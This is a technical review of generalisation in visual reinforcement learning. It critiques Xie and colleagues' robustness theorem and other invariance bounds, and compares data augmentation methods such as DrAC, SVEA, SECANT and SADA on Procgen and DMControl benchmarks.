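Suppose that renderings come from a probability distribution and that the agent trains on a subset holding a share $Z$ of the probability. Write $\eta(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return over the training renderings and $\zeta(\pi)$ for its expected return over all renderings, seen and unseen. Under rendering $f$, the policy acts on the state with probabilities $\mu_f(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid f(s))$. Its $\mathcal R$ is the largest change that a new rendering can cause:

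$$\mathcal R_\pi = \sup_{s,\,f,\,\tilde f} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\mu_f(\cdot \mid s),\ \mu_{\tilde f}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The theorem compares two policies, $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$, which can be the agent before and after an update. It starts from an estimate of the new policy's training return, based on states that the old policy visits:

$$L_\pi(\tilde\pi) = \eta(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[A^{\mu_f}(s,a)\big].$$

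Here $f$ is a training rendering, the new policy chooses $a$, and the advantage $A = Q - V$ measures how much better that action is than the old policy's average. The final result is

$$\zeta(\tilde\pi) \ge L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - C_{\mathrm{train}} D_{\mathrm{train}} - C_\pi \mathcal R_\pi - C_{\tilde\pi} \mathcal R_{\tilde\pi} - C ,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the average total variation between the two policies on training images. With $k = 1 + 2\gamma\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, the coefficients are

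$$C = \frac{2 r_{\max}(1-Z)}{1-\gamma}, \qquad C_{\tilde\pi} = \frac{2\delta_{\mathrm{eval}}(1-Z)}{1-\gamma}\,k_{\mathrm{eval}}, \qquad C_\pi = C_{\tilde\pi}\,k_{\mathrm{train}},$$

$$C_{\mathrm{train}} = \frac{2(1-Z)}{1-\gamma}\big(\delta_{\mathrm{train}} k_{\mathrm{train}} + \delta_{\mathrm{eval}} k_{\mathrm{eval}}\big) + \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{train}}}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

| Symbol | Meaning (sizes ignore the sign) |
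|---|---|
| $r_{\max}$ | largest reward in one step |
| $\delta_{\mathrm{train}}$, $\delta_{\mathrm{eval}}$ | largest advantage of any action, on training and on unseen renderings |
| $\epsilon_{\mathrm{train}}$ | largest average advantage of the new policy's actions in any one state, on training renderings |
| $\sigma_{\mathrm{train}}$, $\sigma_{\mathrm{eval}}$ | largest total variation between old and new policy in any state, on training and on unseen renderings |

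The factor $k$ is there because two policies that differ slightly at each step drift into different states. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a $\sigma$ of only 0.01 makes $k$ about 3.

$\mathcal R$ enters when the proof has to limit how far the old and new policies differ on an unseen rendering $\tilde f$, for which the agent has no data. The triangle inequality allows a detour through a training rendering $f$:

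$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\tilde\mu_{\tilde f}, \mu_{\tilde f}) \le D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\tilde\mu_{\tilde f}, \tilde\mu_f) + D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\tilde\mu_f, \mu_f) + D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu_f, \mu_{\tilde f}) .$$

The first term on the right compares the new policy with itself under two renderings, so it is at most $\mathcal R_{\tilde\pi}$. The last term does the same for the old policy, so it is at most $\mathcal R_\pi$. The middle term compares the two policies on a training image, and its average leads to $D_{\mathrm{train}}$. But that average is over the states visited under $\tilde f$, and replacing these with the states visited under $f$ adds another multiple of $\mathcal R_\pi$, which is why $C_\pi$ has an extra factor of $k_{\mathrm{train}}$.

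### The constant can use up the whole return

If rewards are never negative, the largest possible return is $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and $C$ is $2(1-Z)$ times that. Subtracting $C$ therefore lowers the bound by 2 per cent of the largest possible return at $Z = 0.99$, 20 per cent at $Z = 0.9$, and 100 per cent at $Z = 0.5$. The other terms on the right-hand side together never exceed the new policy's training return. So when $Z$ is one half or less, the theorem guarantees only that the return is at least some number that is zero or negative, which was already certain.

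In Procgen, $Z$ is far below one half. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on as many as 100,000 levels, so if all levels are equally likely, the usual 500 training levels make up at most 0.5 per cent of them. $C$ is then at least 1.99 times the largest possible return. Some games, such as Fruitbot, have negative rewards, which doubles the range of possible returns, but $C$ is still at least 99.5 per cent of that range. If appearance varies continuously, as a background hue can, any finite set of training renderings has $Z = 0$. The theorem then doesn't apply, because Xie and colleagues define the training distribution by dividing by $Z$.

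$C$ also doesn't depend on $\mathcal R$, so the theorem subtracts the full constant even for a policy with $\mathcal R = 0$, which has exactly the same return under every rendering.

### The guarantee is stronger without robustness

The step of the proof that produces $C$ holds for any policy, robust or not: $\eta$ and $\zeta$ never differ by more than $C$. Xie and colleagues also prove a separate lower limit on the new policy's training return. Putting the two together gives

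$$\zeta(\tilde\pi) \ge L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{train}}}{(1-\gamma)^2} D_{\mathrm{train}} - C .$$

This bound is their final result without the two $\mathcal R$ terms and part of $C_{\mathrm{train}}$. The removed terms were all subtracted and cannot be negative, so the shorter bound is at least as strong. Lowering $\mathcal R$ brings the longer bound closer to the shorter one but never past it. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by the same group, contains a lower bound of this simpler kind and notes that once the training levels are fixed, training return is the only term left to improve.

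The theorem doesn't link $\mathcal R$ to distillation either. Xie and colleagues present the theorem and the distillation experiments as two contributions, connected only by a hypothesis. If $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the two peers, mutual distillation would lower $D_{\mathrm{train}}$, but $\mathcal R$ could stay high because two policies can agree on the same images without either being invariant.

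There is also no usable measurement of $\mathcal R$. One version of the paper estimates it as the largest total variation between a policy's actions on original and randomly recoloured frames. It reports 16.51 for PPO and 1.00 for mutual distillation on the game Chaser. Total variation can't exceed 1, so the PPO figure must be another quantity, perhaps a KL divergence. If the mutual distillation figure is a total variation, it is the worst possible value.

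### A direct argument for invariance

In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) consider a policy that reacts only to the current image. Averaging its action probabilities over the images that each state can produce gives a policy that acts on states. They prove that playing this induced policy in the underlying game earns the same expected return as playing the original policy from images. A change of appearance can therefore affect the return only by changing how often the agent takes each action in each state.

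From here it is a short step to a bound that does depend on $\mathcal R$. Imagine two copies of an agent that start in the same state, one seeing rendering $f$ and the other $\tilde f$. Their action probabilities differ by at most $\mathcal R$ in total variation, so their random choices can be paired to make them pick the same action with probability at least $1 - \mathcal R$. As long as they have always agreed, they are in the same state and have earned the same rewards. The chance that they have agreed up to and including step $t$ is at least $(1-\mathcal R)^{t+1}$. Suppose the worst after the first disagreement, that one copy earns $r_{\max}$ at every step and the other earns nothing. Then their expected returns differ by at most

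$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[1 - (1-\mathcal R)^{t+1}\big]\, r_{\max} = \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{\mathcal R}{1 - \gamma + \gamma \mathcal R} .$$

The table gives this limit as a share of the largest possible return. Xie and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.999$ in Procgen.

| $\mathcal R$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 91% |
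| 0.1 | 92% | 99% |

An invariant policy loses no reward, and the largest possible loss shrinks as $\mathcal R$ does, but it remains large unless $\mathcal R$ is tiny. No tighter bound based on $\mathcal R$ alone exists, because some tasks reach this one. One example is a tightrope task that gives a reward of $r_{\max}$ for each correct step and nothing after a fall. An agent that never errs in training but errs with probability $\mathcal R$ per step in front of a new background loses exactly as much as the bound allows.

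Results of this type predate Xie and colleagues' theorem. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) bounds the loss by $\alpha$ times the largest total variation between a policy's actions on true and altered observations, with $\alpha = 2[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]\,r_{\max}$. This bound is also zero for an invariant policy. But at $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 198 times the largest possible return, so the bound is informative only when the total variation is below about 0.005. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) restates the result using the square root of the KL divergence.

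*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of $2\epsilon\gamma\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\alpha$ now stands for the largest total variation and $\epsilon$ for the largest advantage. This limit is false as printed. If it were true, it would be much better, because the $\alpha^2$ would make the loss from a small change in the policy very small. Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$ and the first action decides whether the agent receives 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 1, or nothing. If a new background makes the agent choose wrongly with probability 0.1, its expected loss is 0.1, but the formula allows at most 0.04. Sun and colleagues seem to have left out the term proportional to $\alpha$, which $L_\pi(\tilde\pi)$ supplies in Xie and colleagues' version.

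### Moving backgrounds and new layouts

The theorem assumes a fixed one-to-one rendering, which excludes videos that play independently of the robot unless the frame number becomes part of the state. In that case, $\mathcal R$ would compare different videos only at the same frame number, so a policy whose actions changed with the frame number in the same way for every video would count as perfectly robust. The argument with two copies of the agent avoids this problem. It also works for moving backgrounds, provided that $\mathcal R$ covers any two images of the same state and the agent's actions don't influence the video.

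The theorem is harder to apply to unseen Procgen levels because their layouts are new. A policy with $\mathcal R = 0$ could ignore the background perfectly and still fail to solve an unfamiliar maze. One could treat the layout as part of the state, but then training and test would have different distributions of starting states, and the theorem requires them to be the same.

Garcin and colleagues' limit on the generalisation gap doesn't require a shared layout, because it depends on how much information the actor's representation carries about the level. With 500 training levels, that information can't exceed $\ln 500 \approx 6.2$, so the formula limits the gap to 32 per cent of the largest possible value for any agent. But an agent could memorise all 500 levels and fail on every other one, which would exceed this limit with a gap of 100 per cent. The limit probably needs a broader quantity,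 such as how much information the trained policy as a whole carries about the set of training levels.

### A bound on representations

Lyu and colleagues analyse agents that train on clean images and see distractors only at test time. To separate the policy's influence from chance, they suppose that all of the environment's random numbers are drawn before the episode begins. The next state is then a fixed function of the current state, the action and the number drawn.

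Their agent outputs a continuous action, $\pi(\phi(s))$. They assume that a distractor never moves the representation of any state by more than $\varrho$, that the action changes at most $L_\pi$ times as fast as the representation, and that the reward changes at most $L_r$ times as fast as the action. If physics and starting states are the same in training and test, their theorem limits the difference in return over an episode of $T+1$ steps to

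$$L_r\, L_\pi\, \varrho\; \frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} .$$

The full bound adds terms for differences in physics and starting states, and for having trained on only $n$ episodes. One of these grows with $\sqrt{m/n}$, where $m$ is the number of parameters in the policy, so it is uninformative for a network with a million parameters trained for a few hundred episodes. Lyu and colleagues conclude that $\varrho$ is the quantity to reduce, because it is the only one in the bound that a designer controls. But the bound multiplies $\varrho$ by $L_\pi$, so a less sensitive policy head would help just as much, a possibility they mention in their discussion.

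Unlike the constant $C$, the limit vanishes when $\varrho = 0$. However, the proof compares the rewards for clean and distracted actions along the same sequence of states, although a distracted action normally leads to a different next state. If a task rewards a robot for being near a target, whatever action it takes there, then $L_r = 0$ and the limit on the loss is zero, even if a new background makes the robot walk away from the target.

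Tracking the error from state to state can repair the proof under the same smoothness assumptions. The repaired limit is still proportional to $\varrho$, so reducing $\varrho$ still makes sense, but the coefficient can be very large. If each step can magnify a difference between two states by a factor of 1.05, the accumulated error after 100 steps can be about 2,600 times the error from a single distracted action, and Lyu and colleagues tested episodes of 1,000 steps.

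### Six algorithms under the same distractors

To check the theory, Lyu and colleagues trained six algorithms on clean images from the DMControl Generalization Benchmark for 500,000 steps, with five runs each. They recorded episodes, redrew the same states with new colours or video backgrounds, and measured how much the representation and the action changed.

DrQ, which uses only mild augmentation, generally showed the largest changes in both and is also known to generalise poorly. Three stronger methods showed small changes on most tasks: SODA, which trains the encoder to represent altered views of a state alike; SVEA, which trains the value function on strongly altered images; and PIE-G, which uses an encoder pretrained on photographs. CURL and PAD, which add other training objectives, mostly fell in between, though on a few tasks they showed larger changes than DrQ.

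The changes in action are better evidence than the distances between representations. All six algorithms control the same robot, so their actions share a scale, but the distances do not. The pattern fits the theory, but the algorithms differ in many other ways, and Lyu and colleagues relied partly on earlier studies to judge how well each one generalises. Redrawing recorded states also leaves out accumulating errors, as the proof does.

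They also tested the smoothness of the policy by plotting changes in action against changes in representation for 10,000 pairs of states, then drawing a line just steep enough that no point lay above it. Such a line exists for any finite set of pairs whose states have distinct representations, so its existence doesn't show that the policy is smooth. Its slope would be more informative, because a steep line makes the limit on lost return too loose to be useful.

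Theory therefore gives a reason to make a policy's actions less sensitive to distractors, as long as its training return doesn't fall. It doesn't predict how much return this will preserve, or even which of two agents will do better. An agent whose $\mathcal R$ is near 1 because of one harmless frame may lose nothing, while another with $\mathcal R = 0.01$ could lose half its return on the tightrope.

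## How does data augmentation teach invariance, and what does it cost?

If the background never changes during training, reward alone doesn't teach an agent to ignore it. Data augmentation alters the images, so a network that reacts to the alterations makes errors that training can correct.

Data augmentation works only if the alteration doesn't change the right answer. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) requires an alteration $f$ to satisfy $V(f(o)) = V(o)$ and $\pi(a \mid f(o)) = \pi(a \mid o)$ for every image $o$. Mirroring the image in the coin game breaks this rule because it moves the coin to the agent's other side. Hiding the coin also breaks it.

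### Weak and strong alterations

Weak alterations, such as small crops and shifts, mainly help an agent learn faster. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) introduced RAD, which feeds altered images to an otherwise unchanged algorithm. This alone raised SAC's scores from pixels about fourfold on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020) introduced DrQ, which shifts images at random and can average the critic's estimates over several shifted copies. Random shifts are still used, for instance in *rQdia* (2025) to regularise the critic.

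Weak alterations give little protection against new backgrounds. The walking agent that failed in front of full-screen videos had trained with random cropping.

Strong alterations change the image much more and are meant to make the agent robust. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, introduced random convolution, the recolouring that Xie and colleagues later used to test mutual distillation. Colour jitter varies brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Random overlay, which Hansen and Wang proposed, blends the image $o$ with an unrelated photograph $m$:

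$$\tilde o = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,m ,$$

usually with $\alpha = 0.5$.

### Why strong alterations disrupt training

In image classification, a recoloured photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat". A critic has no such fixed labels. It learns $Q(o_t, a_t)$ from a target that it partly computes itself, which is called bootstrapping:

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(o_{t+1}, a') ,$$

where $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. RAD and DrQ alter the next image $o_{t+1}$ as well as $o_t$. The same recorded step then produces a different target each time the agent trains on it.

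This noise can inflate the critic's targets. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and on altered images the critic values each of them at 9 or 11, independently and with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates averages 10.5. The critic learns the inflated value and uses it in the next target. If this happens at every step with $\gamma = 0.99$, the error grows to about 50. SAC counters the inflation by training two critics and using the lower estimate. But it chooses $a'$ from the altered image, so the actor's mistakes add to the noise.

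In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) identified noisy targets as a main cause of instability. They also argued that when the critic can't fit the altered images well, errors on those images dominate its updates and worsen its estimates on the original images. They compared several ways of training the critic on the walking task, with five runs each. "Plain" in the table means without random convolution.

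| Images for the critic's estimate | Next image in the target | Return in training | Return with new colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | plain | 892 | 520 |
| convolved | convolved | 560 | 569 |
| convolved | plain | 596 | 569 |
| plain and convolved | convolved | 872 | 605 |
| plain and convolved | plain | 833 | 760 |

Removing the noise from the target barely raised the training return, from 560 to 596. Adding plain images to the critic's estimates raised it to 872, even with noisy targets. On this task, most of the lost training return seems to come from leaving plain images out of the critic's estimates. Plain targets may still help with robustness, since the score under new colours rose from 605 to 760, but both scores have standard deviations of nearly 150.

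The harm also depends on how the images are altered. Hansen and Wang trained SAC directly on altered images and tested the agents with a video playing in the sky. Across five tasks, agents trained with cropping alone averaged a return of 521, compared with 277 for those trained on random convolutions and 743 for those trained on overlays.

PPO has a different problem. Its ratio $\rho_t$ is supposed to compare the new policy with the old one on the same image, but RAD puts the altered image only in the numerator:

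$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid f(o_t))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)} .$$

Suppose the agent jumped, and its network gives jumping a probability of 0.9 on the original image but 0.3 on the altered one. PPO's probability ratio is then one third before any update. If the jump turned out badly, the clip function removes the gradient, as it would if training had already made the jump much less likely, and PPO learns nothing from that step. In Raileanu and colleagues' tests on three Procgen games, RAD with greyscale images or random convolutions could do far worse than PPO without augmentation.

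### Penalising changes in the outputs

Raileanu and colleagues fixed the ratio by computing PPO's objective on the original images only. Their method, DrAC, uses the altered images in two separate penalties, one for changes in the policy and one for changes in the value:

$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r \Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid f(o))\big) + \big(V(o) - V(f(o))\big)^2 \Big] .$$

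They trained agents on 200 easy levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, with ten runs per game. For each game they used the best of eight alterations, and they scaled the scores so that PPO's was 100. On unseen levels, RAD averaged 131 and DrAC 138, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of about 10. On the training levels, RAD averaged 109 and DrAC 120. Picking the best of eight alterations inflates both methods' scores, but a version of DrAC that chose the alteration during training, based on recent returns, did as well, averaging 140 on unseen levels. Penalising only changes in the policy gave 127, and penalising only changes in the value gave 115.

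These scores reflect changes in both layout and appearance, so Raileanu and colleagues also measured invariance to the background directly. They replaced only the background of a frame with one from another game and compared the action probabilities before and after. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure that averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for the version of DrAC that chose its own augmentations.

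The policies became less sensitive to changes in the background alone, although nearly two thirds of PPO's sensitivity remained. As with mutual distillation, part of this drop in sensitivity could come from the policies being less confident.

### Original images for the policy, altered images for the encoder

SODA and SVEA train the policy only on original images. The altered images shape the encoder, which the policy shares with another part of the network.

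In SODA, that part performs an extra task. The encoder and two small additional networks turn an altered image into a list of numbers $\hat z$. A slowly updated copy of the encoder and one of those networks turns the original image into $z^*$. The loss is the squared distance between the two after scaling both to length 1:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SODA}} = \left\| \frac{\hat z}{\|\hat z\|} - \frac{z^*}{\|z^*\|} \right\|^2 .$$

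The reinforcement learning loss discourages the encoder from giving the same output for every image.

Hansen and Wang tested SODA on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. With overlays, the walking agent scored 811 under mild colour changes, 692 under strong ones, 768 with a video in the sky and 381 with video across the whole background. SAC with cropping scored 636, 400, 606 and 56 on the same tests.

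SVEA has no extra task. The critic itself learns from both versions of each image, with a target computed from the original next image:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SVEA}} = \tfrac12 \big(Q(o_t, a_t) - y_t\big)^2 + \tfrac12 \big(Q(f(o_t), a_t) - y_t\big)^2 .$$

Only this loss updates the encoder. Hansen and colleagues tried six alterations on five tasks. SVEA learned faster than DrQ with the same alteration in 27 of the 30 cases. DrQ also improved when it averaged over more altered copies, but it then needed about six times as much computing time to match SVEA.

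Hansen and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a cube to a target and tested it with new camera positions, colours, lighting and backgrounds. DrQ succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts in the training scene and 26 per cent in the new scenes. Adding random convolution naively lowered these rates to 13 and 12 per cent, while SVEA with the same alteration achieved 72 and 48 per cent. On an easier reaching task, the naive version did better in the new scenes (77 per cent) than in the training scene (59 per cent). Hansen and colleagues suspect this is because it had learned only from altered images, so the normal scene was unfamiliar.

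Concerns about strong augmentation persisted after SVEA. Echchahed and Castro's 2025 survey still lists noisy value estimates as a drawback, and *DeGuV* (2025) says that enlarging the set of images inevitably lowers sample efficiency, meaning that the agent needs more experience.

### Altering the images after the agent has learned the task

The conflict between learning a task and learning robustness disappears if the agent does one after the other. In SECANT, the method that Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Secant*, proposed, an expert first learns from reward for 500,000 steps with only random cropping. The researchers then freeze it and train a student for up to 30,000 steps without reward. The student sees a strongly altered image and learns to output the action that the expert chooses for the original:

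$$\mathcal L = \|\pi_s(f(o)) - \pi_e(o)\| .$$

The targets come from a frozen expert network that sees only unaugmented images, so augmentation doesn't make them noisy. The first training data come from the expert acting in the environment. After that, the student acts, and the expert provides target actions for the states the student reaches, including those its mistakes lead to.

On the walking task, the expert scored 191 under new colours and the student scored 856. With video backgrounds, the expert scored 244 and the student 842. On a task in which a simulated cheetah runs, the expert scored 100 and the student 582 under new colours. With video backgrounds, the expert scored 102 and the student 428.

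On tasks with a single fixed background, copying the policy into a new network did not produce invariance by itself. Fan and colleagues also trained a student on weakly altered images, and it overfitted to the training scene much as its expert had. Training the expert on strongly altered images didn't work either, because the expert learned the task poorly and its students then did poorly too.

Training the student alongside an expert that was still learning also lowered the scores. Under new colours, the cheetah's average score fell from 582 to 302, with a standard deviation of 248 across runs.

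Ko and Ok (2021), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the timing more closely on Procgen. They used the agent's own frozen policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ as the teacher and minimised

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid f(o))\big) ,$$

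with similar terms for the value estimate. The term for original images preserves what the agent has learned. Without it, the network could become consistent by responding to every image in the same way.

Ko and Ok either alternated this loss with PPO throughout training or applied it only at the end, for the equivalent of 0.5 million steps. The agents trained on 200 levels, all with the same background. The table gives scores as multiples of PPO's, averaged over seven games for random convolution and six for cropping. This cropping is much stronger than in RAD's control tasks, because it keeps a random rectangle of the image and blacks out the rest.

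| Alteration | When | Training levels | New backgrounds | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | during training | 0.88 | 1.92 | 0.70 |
| Random convolution | afterwards | 0.98 | 2.11 | 0.87 |
| Cropping | during training | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.80 |
| Cropping | afterwards | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

Random convolution interfered with learning the games, so it worked better when applied afterwards. Cropping helped the agents learn, but it lost most of its benefit when delayed until the end. Ko and Ok therefore recommend using an augmentation throughout training if it speeds up learning, and postponing it if it helps only at test time.

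Stopping augmentation early doesn't work well in reinforcement learning. In the game Chaser, Ko and Ok used cropping for the first 5 million of 25 million training steps. After they stopped, the policy's responses to original and cropped images diverged again. In image classification, by contrast, augmenting early in training can be enough. A reinforcement learning agent's data and targets keep changing, and the reward doesn't penalize the agent for losing an invariance that it doesn't need in training.

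Ko and Ok usually started the student from the agent's existing weights. Starting from random weights often lowered its test score. They thought this was because the images available at the end of training were less varied than the agent's whole experience.

Applying several alterations at once can hurt performance. On Chaser, DrAC with both random colours and cropping scored 0.16 on the training levels, compared with 5.63 for PPO. Ko and Ok's combined method uses whichever alteration helps during training, or none, and afterwards trains the policy to be invariant to all of them. It scored 7.23 on the training levels and 3.18 on new backgrounds, where PPO scored 0.87.

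### Which changes an alteration protects against

Agents trained with cropping throughout did better than PPO on the training levels and 80 per cent better on new levels, but slightly worse on new backgrounds. Random convolution nearly doubled scores on new backgrounds but lowered them on new levels. An augmentation seems to protect against some changes but not others.

An extension of the linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose the image contains the right action $s$, a colour cue $cs$ and a background cue $bs$, with $c = b = 1$ throughout training. A linear policy outputs

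$$a = (w + pc + qb)\,s .$$

Gradient descent from zero ends at $w = p = q = 1/3$. If augmentation flips the sign of $c$ at random, the policy can be right every time only if $p = 0$ and $w + q = 1$, and training ends at $w = q = 1/2$. The policy now ignores colour but relies more on the background, the other false cue. On a new background with $b = 0$, it outputs only half the right action, whereas without augmentation it would have output two thirds.

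Tests on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark show similar specificity. The table gives average scores across five tasks under strong colour changes and with a video in the sky.

| Method | Alteration in training | New colours | Video in the sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | small shifts | 603 | 578 |
| SODA | random convolution | 850 | 583 |
| SODA | overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA | random convolution | 895 | 687 |
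| SVEA | overlay | 889 | 848 |

The two strong augmentations, random convolution and overlays, work about equally well against new colours, but overlays work far better against moving backgrounds. With random convolution, SVEA scored lower than DrQ on video backgrounds in both walking-robot tasks (612 against 682 for walking, 795 against 873 for standing). But these differences are within the variation between runs, and SVEA scored higher on the other three tasks.

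Fan and colleagues' experiments give a cleaner comparison because all the students copied the same experts and only the augmentation differed. On three tasks, students trained with random convolution averaged 681 under new colours and 439 with video backgrounds. Students trained with blended photographs averaged 601 and 582 in the same two tests.

An augmentation doesn't have to look like the changes a policy will face at test time. SODA and SVEA handled new colours well after training on images overlaid with photographs, which look nothing like a recoloured robot. Hansen and Wang suggest that random convolution captures fewer kinds of variation than overlays do, leaving out textures and local changes of colour. How well an augmentation works probably depends on whether it varies the properties that will change at test time.

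One way to cover more alterations is to mix them. When Fan and colleagues chose at random among random convolution, blended photographs, coloured patches and cropping, the averages rose to 768 under new colours and 674 with videos. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) also combines alterations, to reduce the bias of using only one. In their review of the field, Park and colleagues describe another recent method that generates altered images with the image model Stable Diffusion.

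The wrong augmentation can make an agent less robust. In Hansen and Wang's own cube-pushing task, SODA with random convolution did about as well as SAC in the training scene, with a return of 14.4 against 14.5. In scenes with random colours, SODA scored 1.4 and SAC scored 7.2. Those scenes also changed the camera, lighting and textures, so the SODA policy may have learned to ignore colour but still relied on something else that changed.

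### Changes of camera

Almost all of these tests change colours or backgrounds and leave objects in the same place on the screen. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024) found in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* that SVEA largely fails when the whole image shifts or rotates, even if it trained on shifted and rotated images. SVEA's actor learns only from original images, so it depends on the encoder to remove the change. A convolutional encoder can learn to cancel a change of colour, but when the image rotates, the pattern of its outputs moves too, and only the critic has trained on outputs that have moved in this way.

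Almuzairee and colleagues identify another weakness, which applies to colour changes too. SVEA's loss only requires the critic's final estimate to stay the same under augmentation, and the critic's own layers can achieve this without an invariant encoder. In that case, the actor gains nothing.

Their method, SADA, shows altered images to the actor as well, but judges its actions with a critic that sees the original:

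$$\mathcal L_\pi = -Q\big(o,\ \pi(f(o))\big) ,$$

together with the usual loss on original images. The critic trains as in SVEA. They trained agents on six control-suite tasks with shifts, rotations, convolutions and overlays, then averaged their scores on new scenes.

| Version of SADA | Shifts and rotations | Colours and videos |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 690 | 658 |
| No altered images for the critic | 655 | 432 |
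| Critic judges the actor's actions from altered images | 410 | 581 |

Training the actor on altered images is nearly enough to make a policy robust to shifts and rotations, but robustness to colours and videos depends more on the critic's training. Using the critic to evaluate actions from altered images harms both kinds of robustness. The shift and rotation tests move or turn a flat image. When a real camera moves sideways, it also captures objects from a new angle, which none of these alterations reproduces.

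### Augmentation for pretrained robot policies

SVEA, DrAC and SADA all train small networks from scratch. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, asked which of these methods' recipes carries over to vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They continued training two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, with PPO on ten tabletop tasks and tested them on 1,662 variants with new textures, lighting, object layouts, camera positions or sensor noise.

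Both models performed far worse when the actor trained on altered images. When the actor and critic both trained on overlays, π0.5's success rate on the training tasks was 0.8 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent without augmentation. Grooten and Vanschoren think the altered images caused PPO to clip too many of its updates, which is consistent with Raileanu and colleagues' warning about PPO's probability ratio. DrAC keeps altered images out of that ratio, so its penalties might still work for these models.

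Altering only the critic's images, as SVEA does, raised π0.5's average success on the variants from 73.9 to 81.7 per cent. The same overlays left GR00T's average at 66.0, but random shifts raised it to 76.0. The results by type of change partly repeat the earlier pattern:

| Model and critic's images | Camera position | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, original | 45.7% | 40.7% |
| π0.5, overlay | 55.1% | 67.8% |
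| π0.5, shift | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| GR00T, original | 39.4% | 50.4% |
| GR00T, overlay | 34.0% | 59.3% |
| GR00T, shift | 58.8% | 58.4% |

Shifts helped most with new camera positions, where overlays did not help GR00T. The match is weaker for sensor noise, where shifts helped GR00T almost as much as overlays did. In both models, combining the two alterations gave a lower average than using the better one alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

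The explanation for SVEA's success can't apply here because Grooten and Vanschoren froze the pretrained part of the network that processes images, so the critic's training couldn't make the actor's visual features more invariant. The altered images could influence the actor only through the critic's estimates of which actions had turned out well. π0.5's success rate in the training scenes also rose, from 93.2 to 98.0 per cent, so better estimates might simply have taught the actor the tasks more thoroughly.

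## Can invariance be trained directly as an objective?

Data augmentation protects an agent mainly against the kinds of change that its designers thought of. A training objective can define irrelevant differences more generally, as those that don't affect reward. If two images lead to the same rewards now and later, the encoder should represent them alike, however different they look.

### Distance measured by rewards and futures

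Bisimulation formalizes this idea. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states.

In one version of the coin game, the agent can step right or wait, and reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. One image shows the coin two steps away on a red background, and another shows the same scene on cyan. Neither action gives an immediate reward in either image. Stepping right from each leads to an image with the coin one step away, and these two images again differ only in background colour. Stepping right again gives a reward of 1 in both. Every sequence of actions gives the same rewards from both starting images, so they are bisimilar.

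Bisimilarity is all or nothing, and a reward of 0.999 in place of 1 would be enough to break it. A bisimulation metric replaces it with a distance. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, start from this form:

$$d(s_i, s_j) = \max_a \Big[ (1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a) - R(s_j,a)\big| + c\, W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_j,a);\, d\big) \Big] ,$$

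where $c$ lies between 0 and 1. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The distance $d$ appears on both sides, but only one $d$ satisfies the equation.

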